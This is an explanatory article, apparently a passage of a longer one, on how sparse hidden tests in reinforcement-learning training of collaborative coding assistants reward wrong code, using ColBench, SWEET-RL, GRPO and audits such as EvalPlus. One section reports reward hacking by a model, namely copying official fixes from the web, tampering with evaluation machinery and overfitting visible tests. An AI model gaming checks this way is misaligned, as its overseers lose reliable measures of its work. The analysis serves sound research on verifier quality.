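# Sparse hidden tests and incorrect code in the training of collaborative coding assistants

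## How a coding conversation is graded by hidden tests

A collaborative coding assistant is a language model that talks with a user over several turns and then delivers code. The conversation matters because people seldom spell out everything they want from a program before they ask for it. A user might ask for a function that summarises a log without mentioning their firm views on which entries count and what should happen when the log is empty, leaving the assistant to guess or ask.

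Reinforcement learning can teach a model to ask questions and use the answers. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. Few developers can afford to pay people to hold thousands of these conversations, so a second language model plays the user. This simulated user answers the assistant's questions using information the assistant cannot see.

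The verifier is the program that decides the reward. For code, it usually consists of unit tests, each of which calls the finished program with a fixed input and compares the output with an expected value. The assistant never sees these hidden tests, which run only on its final code. Running them takes little time or compute, but a requirement that no test checks has no effect on the reward, so code that ignores it can score as well as code that meets it. A test suite is sparse when it has too few tests, or tests that are too similar, to check every requirement.

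### A ColBench task from request to reward

ColBench (Collaborative Agent Bench) is a public benchmark built on this plan. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, March 2025), a paper from UC Berkeley and FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, introduced it along with a training method also called SWEET-RL. One half of ColBench covers web page design and is scored by comparing images. The other half covers backend programming and uses hidden tests.

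A backend task starts with a short description of a Python function and its signature (its name and inputs). In one example, the user wants a function that processes events and interactions in the life of someone called Renesmee and returns a summary of the interactions. The request doesn't specify how an interaction is represented as data or what the summary should include. A sensible assistant starts by asking about the interaction log.

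The simulated user, which in the standard setup is Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then replies briefly in ordinary language. It can see the reference solution, the program that ColBench treats as correct. The exchange can last up to 10 rounds. At the end, the assistant submits a function of up to 50 lines, and the verifier runs it on 10 hidden tests. The reward is 1 if the code passes and 0 otherwise.

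That single number is a terminal reward, which the assistant receives only once, when the conversation ends. A good question in the second round gets no reward of its own. Code that fails one test out of ten gets the same zero as code that crashes on the first line.

The setup contains two versions of what the user wants. The reference solution is the complete version, and the simulated user answers the assistant's questions from it. The tests, which determine the reward, are a sample of ten inputs with their expected outputs. An assistant could ask about an edge case, get a true answer, and write code that handles it, yet earn no extra reward because none of the ten inputs includes that case.

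How likely hidden tests are to miss incorrect code depends on where the tests came from. For ColBench, a language model wrote the functions, the descriptions and the tests, and Zhou and colleagues kept a task only if the function passed its own tests. This filter removes tasks whose expected outputs contradict the reference function, which would otherwise penalize correct code. It doesn't ensure that the tests are strong, since a task with ten tests that all use the same easy input could also pass. Because a model wrote both the function and the tests, a case missing from the tests may be exactly the kind that needed testing.

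A stricter filter would also require the tests to reject at least one incorrect program. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a filter that does this. The team, which develops the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, builds training tasks from real code changes on GitHub. Its pipeline accepts tests only if they fail on the repository before the fix and pass afterwards. The team writes that even this doesn't guarantee that the tests match what the instruction asks for.

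Zhou and colleagues also inspected by hand the tasks in ColBench's test set, which are used to measure an assistant after training. Their published training recipe has no step for reading or screening the 10,000 training tasks. It takes stored conversations and goes straight to a script that runs the tests. The training tasks are the ones that matter for what a model learns from bad rewards, and even a careful inspection of the test set reveals little about individual training tasks.

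### From rewards to a trained model

A reward of 0 or 1 has to become a change in the model's parameters somehow. Two methods dominate the work on conversational coding.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs only pairs: two outputs for the same task, one better and one worse. For each output, the method compares the probability that the model in training gives it with the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. Call the logarithm of that ratio the output's gain. The loss for one pair is then

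loss = −log σ( β × [gain of the better output − gain of the worse output] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant (0.1 in the ColBench recipe). Training lowers the loss, and so makes the better output more probable relative to the worse one. Where hidden tests are the judge, "better" means that the code at the end did better on the tests.

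The simplest way to apply this to conversations is to treat each whole conversation as one output. But a conversation of eight turns may succeed because of a single question, and the pair doesn't show which one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. SWEET-RL addresses it with a critic, a second model that scores individual turns.

Zhou and colleagues started from 15,000 recorded conversations in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the simulated user, played the assistant. They ran the final code from each conversation against its tests and used the results to pair better conversations with worse ones. They then trained the critic on these pairs. The critic is given the reference solution, which the assistant never is. Its score for a turn is the same logarithmic gain as in DPO, averaged over the turn's tokens (word pieces). They trained it so that the turn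 scores in the better conversation add up to more than those in the worse one.

After finishing the critic, the researchers used it to train the assistant. At a given point in a conversation, the assistant model proposed several replies, the critic ranked them, and the researchers used pairs from that ranking for ordinary DPO. Training can therefore favor a question before any code exists. Only the critic needs the reference solution, so the trained assistant works without it.

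The critic has access to the reference, which helps it give a high score to a question about a real requirement. But its training labels come from the hidden tests, so if wrong code happens to pass, the training data can list that conversation as the better of its pair.

The results are dated, since the assistant was a small model from 2024, but they give a sense of how much the conversation helps. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 6.9% of tasks when it wrote the function without any conversation, and on 22.4% when it could talk to the simulated user first. After training with SWEET-RL, it reached 40.4%, 6 percentage points above the best competing method for multi-turn training and about the same as GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model.

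The jump from 6.9% to 22.4% is good evidence that the tests catch many missing requirements. If they caught none, talking would hardly have helped. The 6.9% is harder to interpret, because a success rate doesn't distinguish between tasks where the short description may have been enough, tasks where the model may have guessed well, and tasks where the tests may not have checked what the description left out.

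The second method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It skips the pairs and the critic. For each task the model produces a group of complete rollouts, and each rollout's reward is compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces a rollout, or discourages it if the advantage is negative. If one conversation out of five passes the tests, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the conversation that passed has an advantage of 2 and the other four have −0.5 each. In the basic version, training equally reinforces every token the assistant wrote in the successful conversation, from its first question to the last line of code.

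This is current practice. *MIMESIS* (October 2026), a paper on training better simulated users, optimises its assistant this way. It uses a group of complete conversations for each task, keeps the simulated user fixed, and applies updates only to the assistant's own words.

If all five conversations in a group pass, or all five fail, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero and the group contributes nothing to training. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on ColBench, one of its three training environments. Early in training, 31.3% of groups showed no difference in reward when the assistant was Qwen2.5-7B, and 34.5% when it was Qwen3-4B. Some failures in these groups are what the paper calls "honorable failures", in which the assistant got the right information from the user but wrote incorrect code.

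The method adds a second reward for informative turns. After the user replies, it compares the probability of the assistant's next message given that reply with the probability of the same message if the reply had been "No information found." A large difference means that the reply changed what the assistant did, so the turn that prompted the reply gets credit. This reward counts for more when the outcomes in a group are nearly identical. Training with it raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ColBench from 14.0% to 42.6%, while three other reinforcement learning methods raised it to between 32.7% and 35.2%.

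When Kong and colleagues removed the task reward and kept only the one for information, Qwen3-4B reached 28.5%, compared with 43.9% with both rewards and 15.3% with no training. Learning to seek information therefore accounts for a little under half of the gain by itself, and the rest requires a signal about whether the finished work is correct.

Some projects use tests for only part of the reward. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a training framework from early 2025, combines them with measures of how pleasant the conversation is. Its coding tasks come from BigCodeBench, an existing set of programming problems with tests, and GPT-4o-mini plays the user. A conversation's reward is the score of its final solution, minus a penalty for length, plus a score between 0 and 1 from a language model that judges qualities such as engagement. For code, the solution's score is its pass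 rate on the tests. The length penalty grows with each token that the user has to read or write, up to a maximum of 1, which it reaches at 2,000 tokens under the setting for coding tasks.

Wu and colleagues score each candidate reply by simulating up to two further turns of the conversation, three times over, and averaging the rewards. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant writes code at once and, unasked, converts everything to lower case and removes common words such as "the". Another reply asks about the user's preferences instead. Neither reply would earn a reward if its code were tested immediately, since the first contains wrong code and the second contains none, but the question scores much higher once the simulated turns are taken into account.

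The pass rate rose modestly, from 9.3% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B to between 11.7% and 14.0%, depending on the training method. The tests also count for less of the reward than in ColBench. Style and length together can shift the total by up to 2 points and the tests by only 1, so a short, engaging conversation that ends in failing code can outscore a long, dull one that ends in working code.

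### When passing code is wrong

To illustrate the possible errors, suppose a shop wants a function, `average_rating(ratings)`, that takes a list of whole numbers and returns a product's average rating. Customers give one to five stars. The shop's database stores a 0 for customers who bought the product but never rated it, so the function has to skip the zeros. The first request is only for the average rating, with no mention of the zeros.

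Skipping the zeros is a hidden requirement, meaning that the first request does not state it and the assistant has to ask about it or infer it. In ColBench's terms, the reference solution skips zeros, and the simulated user will tell the assistant to do the same if it asks whether the list can contain missing ratings.

Many tasks that look similar have no such requirement. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) also trains models over several turns and grades the result on private tests. But its turns consist of error reports from a second, public set of tests, and the first prompt alone determines which code is correct, so the model could in principle write the right program at any point without learning anything more. With the ratings function, the model could only do that by luck, because the plain average is a reasonable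 reading of the request until somebody mentions the zeros.

Now suppose an assistant asks no questions and writes code that divides the sum of the list by its length. For the list [4, 5, 3] this gives 4, which is correct. For [4, 0, 5] it gives 3, but the correct answer is 4.5. If all ten hidden tests use lists without a zero, the incorrect code passes every test and earns a reward of 1. Incorrect code that is rewarded for passing the tests is called a false positive. Adding a hundred more lists without a zero would not catch the error, so a large test suite can still be sparse.

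A single test list containing a zero would catch the mistake if the reward requires passing every test. If the reward were the share of tests passed, as in some other setups, the plain average would still score 0.9 out of 1. Partial credit gives a struggling model something to learn from, but it also rewards code that misses the point of the conversation.

The opposite error is a false negative, correct code that fails the tests. Suppose the reference solution rounds its result to two decimal places, though the shop does not need it to. The hidden test then expects 4.33 for [4, 4, 5]. A function that correctly skips zeros but returns 4.3333 fails, and the assistant gets a score of zero. *The Verification Horizon* explains that in training, false positives reinforce wrong behaviour and false negatives penalise right behaviour. Keeping only tasks whose reference solution passes its own tests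 would not prevent either error in this example, because the reference passes in both cases.

Conversation makes both errors easier to make. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 109 coding tasks from recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. They point out that narrow tests can require incidental details of one implementation, as in the rounding problem, and that grading by execution alone can miss requirements the user added later in the session, as in the problem with the zeros. So instead of grading by tests alone, they kept the tests as evidence and had a language model judge each result against a fixed list of goals.

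The assistant wrote the plain average because most programmers would write that first, and its code passed the tests without any attempt to deceive. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by exploiting the grading. The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive. Ordinary false positives arise passively from gaps in the tests, while reward hacking involves an active step by the model, such as finding the official fix on the internet and copying it.

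The team reviewed rollouts of one of its models on repository tasks, where an agent can run commands, read files and sometimes reach the web. Among the shortcuts the model took, only looking for an answer outside the task went with an above-average pass rate. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of all rollouts. It retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of rollouts and passed 72.3% of those. It tampered with the evaluation machinery in 8.3% of rollouts and passed 41.5% of those, and it overfit to visible tests in 30.0% and passed 51.6% of those. These are correlations, and a model may tamper mainly on tasks it is already failing.

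An assistant in ColBench has few such opportunities to game the tests. It exchanges messages with a simulated user and submits one function, with no web access, no repository to search and no visible tests to fit, so false positives there should mostly be accidental. Accidental or not, a false positive earns a reward of 1, and training reinforces the code equally. The two kinds need different fixes. One more test, with a zero in the list, would be enough to fail the plain average, but it would not stop a model from copying an official solution it found online.

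## What the final reward can teach about a requirement no test checks

A hidden requirement affects the final reward only if at least one test gives a different result when the code ignores it. Simple arithmetic shows how much an assistant can still learn when many test suites have no such test. The arithmetic uses only the reward rule and probabilities invented for the shop's ratings function, so it shows what training would favor under stated assumptions, not how often real training goes wrong.

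In that example, the correct function skips the zeros that stand for missing ratings. The assistant can find this out by asking, or it can guess.

### How often a suite misses the zeros

Suppose that each test list contains a zero with probability p, independently of the other lists. A suite of n tests misses the requirement if none of its lists contains a zero:

miss probability = (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 and the ten tests ColBench uses, the miss probability is 0.60, so the plain average would earn the full reward in about six out of ten tasks like this one. If zeros are rarer, with p = 0.02, the miss probability for ten tests rises to 0.82. At the same p, a hundred tests lower it to 0.13, and getting it below 0.05 takes 149.

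Strictly speaking, p should count only the lists on which right and wrong code give different answers. A list of only zeros may not be one of them. If the reference solution returns 0 when there are no ratings, the plain average also returns 0.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the tests are independent. A single language model wrote all ten tests for each ColBench task, and whatever led it to leave zeros out of one list probably led it to leave them out of the others. In the extreme case, the model puts a zero in every list for one task in 20 and in no list for the other 19. Each test still contains a zero with probability 0.05, but the suite misses the requirement in 95% of tasks, however many tests it has.

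Real suites probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, describe the middle ground with an effective number of tests:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the tests' chances of catching the error. It is 0 for independent tests and 1 for tests that always succeed or fail together. With p = 0.05 again and a mild correlation of ρ = 0.1, ten tests are equivalent to about five independent ones, and the miss probability rises from 0.60 to 0.76. A hundred tests are equivalent to about nine, for a miss probability of 0.62. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here, so no number of tests brings the miss probability below 0.60. The formula is an approximation, but Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran randomly generated tests on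 wrong submissions to programming contests. The share of wrong programs the tests caught leveled off below 100%.

There is also direct evidence that model-written tests share blind spots. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four language models write tests for Java functions under four prompting strategies, and checked which unusual inputs the tests tried. For parameters that take a number, the tests tried a zero in 42% to 81% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. They tried a negative number in only 23.8% of cases and an empty string or collection in 38.8%. The same kinds of input tended to be missing whichever model wrote the tests. (The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments.)

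The ratings function differs from these cases in two ways. Its zeros are inside a list, where a test writer may be less likely to think of them than when zero is the whole input. But its reference solution contains a line that skips zeros, which gives a model that can see it a strong hint about what to test. Such hints don't always work. When a function compared a parameter with a fixed number, a plain prompt led to a test at exactly that number in at most half of the cases.

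Having the code in view can even make tests worse. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) gave models conversations in which the models had apparently just written a faulty program, then asked them for tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% when the same models saw only the task description. This suggests that tests tend to inherit the assumptions of the code they come with. It doesn't mean that ColBench's tests are wrong, because the benchmark's reference functions are correct by definition.

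Asking for more tests doesn't reliably fix this. When Konstantinou and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the code and had it check its own work, it wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the task description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults. A replication study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), found only a weak correlation between the size of a model-written suite and the share of real bugs it caught. For a given p, then, the simple formula is probably optimistic.

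### Asking compared with guessing

Whether training favors a question depends on how much more reward an assistant earns by asking it. Three probabilities settle this in the ratings example:

- s is the chance that the assistant gets the rest of the code right.
- g is the chance that it guesses the hidden requirement correctly without asking.
- m is the chance that the tests miss the requirement.

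An assistant that asks learns about the zeros, so it passes whenever the rest of its code is right. One that guesses also needs either a correct guess or tests that don't notice the wrong one. Their average rewards are

reward for asking = s

reward for guessing = s × [g + (1 − g) × m]

and the difference between them simplifies to

gain from asking = s × (1 − g) × (1 − m)

With s = 0.8 and g = 0.3, the gain shrinks quickly as the tests get worse. The last column subtracts a penalty of 0.05 for asking.

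| Miss probability | Reward for asking | Reward for guessing | Gain from asking | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

A penalty of 0.05 for asking is realistic in some training setups. Under CollabLLM's length penalty, for example, a question and answer that add 100 tokens to the conversation would reduce the reward by that much. Training then favors not asking once the miss probability exceeds about 0.91. The threshold is lower when the requirement is easier to guess, falling to 0.69 if g is 0.8. This is partly desirable, since a question with a predictable answer wastes the user's time, but the tests also lower the value of useful questions.

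The calculation assumes that the simulated user's answer resolves the question, but it doesn't always. Zhou and colleagues print several conversations about one ColBench task, a function that decides whether a government should recognize a tribe. The reference solution requires an ancestry ratio of at least 0.25 and three documents, unless the tribe already has recognition. In one conversation, the untrained assistant asked about the conditions and soon learned of the 25% threshold. In another, the assistant trained with SWEET-RL asked about the ratio repeatedly, but the simulated user kept replying that it wasn't sure of the figure, even though it could see the reference. The assistant's final function omitted the ratio. A test would catch this omission only if it included a tribe that has all the documents but falls below the threshold.

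If the answer reveals the requirement only with probability a, and the assistant must otherwise guess, the gain from asking is multiplied by a. With a = 0.5 and m = 0.6, the gain falls from 0.22 to 0.11.

The factor (1 − m) is a special case of a more general result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and explains that, under a simple model, these errors multiply the learning signal by Youden's J. This is the share of correct code that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect code that it accepts. In the ratings example, the verifier accepts all correct code and accepts code whose only fault is the zeros with probability m, so J is 1 − m. But the simple model assumes that errors depend only on whether the code is correct. With hidden tests, errors also depend on the task, which makes an average over tasks misleading.

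### What happens on a single task

The miss probability of 0.6 is an average over a collection of tasks. Each task has a fixed set of tests, in which either some list contains a zero or none does. If none does, m is 1 for that task, and the gain from asking is s × (1 − g) × 0, which is zero whatever the values of s and g. The average gain of 0.22 comes from a gain of 0.56 on four tasks in ten and no gain on the other six.

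More attempts at the same task don't help. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, so that program is rewarded every time. If the verifier instead flipped a random share of its verdicts, the errors would tend to average out over many attempts.

GRPO compares rollouts within a group, but this doesn't help it teach a requirement that no test checks. Suppose an assistant attempts the ratings task eight times and no test contains a zero. Two rollouts ask about missing ratings and produce correct code. Two guess, write the plain average and pass anyway. The other four fail because of unrelated bugs. The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so all four passing rollouts get an advantage of 1 and the four failures get −1.

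With a verifier that caught the error, only the two correct rollouts would earn a reward. Each would have an advantage of 1.73, and each of the other six, including the two that guessed, would have an advantage of −0.58. The weak tests therefore clearly encourage the guess instead of mildly discouraging it, and they give less encouragement to the rollouts that asked. Zhang notes that when correct and incorrect code both pass in a group, they receive the same advantage. Groups in which all the passing code is wrong are worse still, and they made up 12% to 14% of the groups with any pass in Zhang's experiments.

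Every rollout in the group faces the same ten tests, so the suite accepts every one that uses a plain average. Comparing several rollouts would offer some protection if the verifier's errors were independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a similar effect on mathematics problems, where the verifier compares a final answer with a reference. In groups of eight, the correlation between verifier errors was 0.53, so each group gave about as much information as 1.7 independent rollouts. Some of that correlation may come from problem difficulty rather than from the verifier.

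On a task whose tests miss the zeros, asking and guessing pass equally often, so over many groups training doesn't consistently favor either. It reinforces whichever approach happens to appear in the passing rollouts. Weak tests therefore don't teach guessing by themselves, but they put no steady pressure on the model to ask.

### How a preference pair can be reversed

DPO, which learns from pairs of conversations, has the same problem in a different form, because the final reward determines which conversation in each pair counts as better.

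The assistant might have two conversations about the ratings function, again with no zeros in the tests. In conversation A, it asks whether the list can contain missing ratings, learns about the zeros and writes code that skips them. But it uses Python's whole-number division by mistake, so its function returns 4 for [4, 4, 5] instead of 4.33 and fails. In conversation B, the assistant asks nothing, writes the plain average and passes. The pair goes into the training data with B ranked as better.

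Neither program is correct, but A's bug is unrelated to the question the assistant asked. When DPO treats each conversation as one output, it lowers the probability of everything the assistant wrote in A relative to B, including that question. A single test with a zero would have prevented this, because both conversations would have failed and, with equal rewards, would not have formed a pair.

The numbers from the earlier example show how common reversed pairs could be. In one conversation the assistant asks, and in the other it guesses wrong. Each has a 0.8 chance of getting the rest of the code right. If the tests miss the zeros, the asking conversation passes alone with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and so does the guessing conversation, so half of the usable pairs are reversed. If the tests include a zero, the wrong guess never passes and no pair is reversed. About 19% of usable pairs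 are reversed if the tests miss the zeros in 60% of tasks, and 44% if they miss them in 95%.

Reversed pairs also reach SWEET-RL's critic, which learns to give the turns in B a higher total score than the turns in A. Zhou and colleagues also tested a simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, which trains the assistant to imitate only its successful conversations. This method can't produce reversed pairs, but if a wrong program passes the tests, the assistant is trained to imitate the conversation that produced it.

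### Code that meets nine requirements out of ten

If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, code that fails only on the zeros can score 0.9, whereas it would score 0 under ColBench's all-or-nothing rule. But if no test checks the zeros, the code scores 1 under both rules, so partial credit can't provide information about a requirement that isn't tested.

When some test does check the zeros, the choice of rule matters a great deal for the value of asking. Under the fractional rule, a wrong guess loses only the tests whose lists contain a zero, which is a share p of them on average. If code with an unrelated bug still earns nothing, the gain from asking becomes

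gain with fractional reward = s × (1 − g) × p

With s = 0.8, g = 0.3 and p = 0.05, the fractional gain is 0.03, compared with 0.22 for ten independent tests under the all-or-nothing rule. Moving from 10 tests to 100 raises the all-or-nothing gain to almost 0.56, because the wrong guess fails if even one test list contains a zero. The fractional gain doesn't depend on the number of tests, so it stays at 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for asking. A larger suite therefore makes a question more valuable only if one failed test can greatly reduce the reward.

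Fractional rewards give a struggling model something to learn from, and they also reduce the penalty for correct code when a test is wrong. If correct code fails one faulty test out of ten, it gets no reward under the all-or-nothing rule but 90% of the full reward under the fractional rule.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise. Code that passes every test gets a reward of 1.1, code that passes none gets −0.1, and anything in between gets one tenth of the share of tests it passed, so passing nine tests out of ten gets 0.09. The researchers chose this rule because they expected some faulty tests to survive their filters, and because small rewards for partial success guide the model's learning.

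The effect of each rule is easiest to see in a GRPO group. Suppose that two of eight rollouts meet all ten requirements, two meet nine, and four crash on every test. If one test checks each requirement, the advantages are:

| Reward rule | Meets all ten | Meets nine | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Fraction of tests passed | 1.10 | 0.89 | −1.00 |
| Zhang and colleagues' compromise | 1.71 | −0.32 | −0.70 |

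Under the fractional rule, training reinforces code that ignores the zeros almost as strongly as correct code. The compromise discourages that code, though less than it discourages code that crashes. The fractional rule does much better if every rollout in the group meets at least nine requirements. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when a group has only two distinct scores, a gap of 0.1 between them counts as much as a gap of 1.

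The practical benefit of the compromise seems small. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on programming-contest problems, and it scored 68.4 on the LiveCodeBench benchmark with this reward and 67.8 without it. Contest problems state their requirements in full, so the result is weak evidence about how the reward affects the questions an assistant asks a user.

Zhou and colleagues also report the share of tests passed on ColBench, which gives a rough idea of how common near misses are. The assistant trained with SWEET-RL passed 56.8% of all tests and fully solved 40.4% of tasks, so on the tasks it failed, its code passed about 28% of the tests on average. Most of its failures were therefore probably larger than one forgotten edge case, although a mixture of crashes and near misses could produce the same average.

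### Objections to the argument

If the tests reward questions on four tasks in ten, the assistant may plausibly learn a general habit of asking and apply it to the other six, because it doesn't learn each task separately. The large benefit of conversation in ColBench supports part of this argument, since getting information from the user raises the reward on many of its tasks.

However, the habit will cover untested requirements only if the assistant can't tell which kinds of question raise its reward. Suppose that tests check the format of the input data in 80% of tasks and the treatment of missing values in 5%. With the other values as before, a question about format gains 0.40 and a question about missing values loses 0.02. Training would then favor an assistant that asks about formats but not about missing values. This could happen because the gaps in model-written tests aren't random.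 Shi and colleagues found that the same kinds of input were missing across models and prompts. The general habit would be much safer if the gaps were spread evenly over all kinds of requirement.

Another reply is that asking may carry no penalty. This is nearly true in ColBench, where the reward has no length penalty and the prompt for programming tasks includes an instruction, in capital letters, to try to ask clarifying questions. Without a penalty, the gain from asking is never negative in the basic calculation, so an assistant that already asks has no reason to stop.

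Several other conditions would also have to hold. The ten-round limit must leave enough room that a question about zeros doesn't displace one whose answer helps pass the tests. The answer must not make the code harder to get right. A function that skips zeros has more parts than a plain average, so it has more places for bugs. If the asking assistant gets the rest of its code right 80% of the time and the guessing assistant 85% of the time, asking lowers the average reward by 0.05 on tasks whose tests miss the zeros, even with no penalty for the question. The assistant must also use what it learns, but on those same tasks it gets the same reward whether it acts on the answer about missing ratings or ignores it.

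One objection is that the SWEET-RL critic might give a high score to a question about missing ratings even if no test contains a zero, because its input includes the reference solution, which has a line that skips zeros.

Whether the critic would credit a question about an untested requirement depends on how it generalizes. Zhou and colleagues train it to estimate a turn's advantage, defined as the change in expected reward that results from the turn. On a task whose tests miss the zeros, asking about them doesn't change the expected reward, so the correct advantage is zero, and a critic that learned its target perfectly would give the question no credit. The objection therefore holds only if the critic errs in a helpful direction. It would have to learn from well-tested tasks that questions about conditions in the reference tend to lead to success, and then apply this pattern where the tests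 don't support it. Reversed pairs would also have to be rare enough that the critic still learns this pattern.

That kind of generalization may well happen. In one example from the paper, the critic preferred a question that revealed that the returned list could contain duplicates, a detail a hurried programmer might miss. Access to the reference also helps, since the assistant's success rate fell from 40.4% to 31.2% when Zhou and colleagues took it away from the critic. But success there means passing the hidden tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether the critic gives credit for anything outside them. To find out, researchers would need to look at the critic's scores for questions about untested requirements, or test the trained assistant's code against those requirements.

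## How often accepted code is wrong

The arithmetic so far used invented miss probabilities. Several teams have audited real test suites by looking for incorrect programs that pass, and their results give a rough idea of the true values.

An audit can report the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong program, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. For the same tests, these numbers can differ by a factor of about ten, because a suite may accept a kind of wrong program that models rarely write. The share of accepted programs that are wrong measures how much of the reward goes to incorrect code. The share of wrong programs that the tests accept is closest to the miss probability in the ratings example.

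### Short functions with about nine tests

We found no direct audit of ColBench's tests. The closest match in solution length and number of tests is a set of 185 Python tasks that Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) wrote and then audited for *CodeAssay*. The reference solutions average 20 lines and the released suites average 9.2 tests, while ColBench has a 50-line limit and ten tests per task. CodeAssay has no simulated user, so the written description has to contain every requirement.

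A member of the team who hadn't written the tasks tried to break them, partly by constructing wrong programs that would pass. The auditor succeeded on 59 of the first 138 tasks, or 43%. The tests for 28 of the 138, including some of those 59, required something the description never mentioned. The team repaired the tasks it could and dropped three. The repairs raised the number of checks per task from about six to about nine.

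To see how the repairs affected the grading of ordinary code, Siddeeq and colleagues ran both the old and the repaired tests on 1,890 programs by seven commercial models. The old tests accepted 83 programs that the repaired ones rejected, about 5% of all the programs the old tests accepted. The old tests caught only half of the programs that failed the repaired tests. Because another 87 programs went from fail to pass, the overall pass rate hardly changed (91.0% before, 91.2% after).

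The models that wrote these programs worked from the repaired descriptions, saw about half of the repaired tests, and had one chance to fix code that failed those tests. Many easy errors had therefore disappeared before the regrading. For an assistant that sees no tests, as in ColBench, the 5% is probably too low, and the figure of one wrong program in two may be too high.

The usual measure of a test suite is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) found that only 13.6% of the code benchmarks that grade with tests publish it. A suite with high coverage can still miss many faults. The repaired CodeAssay suites execute 98.5% of the statements in the reference solutions, but when a tool introduced 4,008 small faults into those solutions, one at a time, the tests detected only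 82.6% of them. The hidden tests alone, about five per task, detected 74.8%. Some of the undetected faults may not change what the program does, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. In the ratings function, for example, a test on the list [4, 5, 3] executes the line that skips zeros, but the list contains no zeros, so the test doesn't check that they are skipped.

Some test suites accept code that does nothing. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) describes a check of CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real projects. On 26 of the 210 tasks whose reference solution passed its own tests, an empty function or one that returned a fixed value also passed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports an automated audit of all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, the source of CollabLLM's coding tasks. The audit found 122 tasks where a trivial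 program could pass, even though the tests had passed a first round of screening for fairness. An assistant trying to solve the task won't often write such a program, but a suite that accepts one is unlikely to catch a missed edge case.

Experts write the tests for programming contests, so contests offer a comparison. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 human-written programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted as solutions to 106 problems. A coding agent wrote new tests for each problem, using only the problem statement and one correct solution. A submission counted as wrong if it crashed or disagreed with independently written solutions on an input that the problem statement allows.

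The agent found 589 wrong submissions, or 2.9% of those accepted, and combining the results of five agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4%. The 589 came from 74 of the 106 problems, so about 70% of these expert-written test suites had accepted at least one wrong submission. With up to 200 submissions per problem in the sample, somebody usually finds even a narrow gap in the tests. A training run also makes many attempts at each task.

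### How EvalPlus found the gaps in HumanEval

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python tasks from OpenAI. It has an average of 9.6 tests per task, almost the same number as ColBench. In 2023 it was one of the most popular benchmarks for comparing coding models. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) audited it in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* using EvalPlus, a system they built to generate extra tests automatically.

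EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT for seed inputs. The prompt contains the reference solution, a few existing test inputs, and an instruction to write difficult or unusual cases. This produces about 30 seeds per task.

A simpler program then makes more inputs from the seeds by type-aware mutation, which changes each input in a way that suits its data type. It raises or lowers a whole number by 1, deletes or repeats a list item, or cuts a piece out of a string. It adds the changed inputs to the pool, where it can change them again, until there are about 1,000 more. For the ratings function, this could turn [1, 4, 5] into [0, 4, 5], supplying the missing zero even if ChatGPT had never suggested one.

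Some of the new inputs would be unfair, such as a negative length. EvalPlus removes them with input contracts, which are conditions at the start of a function, for example that n must be greater than 0. The researchers wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks. This step needs care when a task has a hidden requirement, because someone who had read only the shop's first request might write a contract that every rating must be between 1 and 5. EvalPlus would then throw away the inputs that expose the error.

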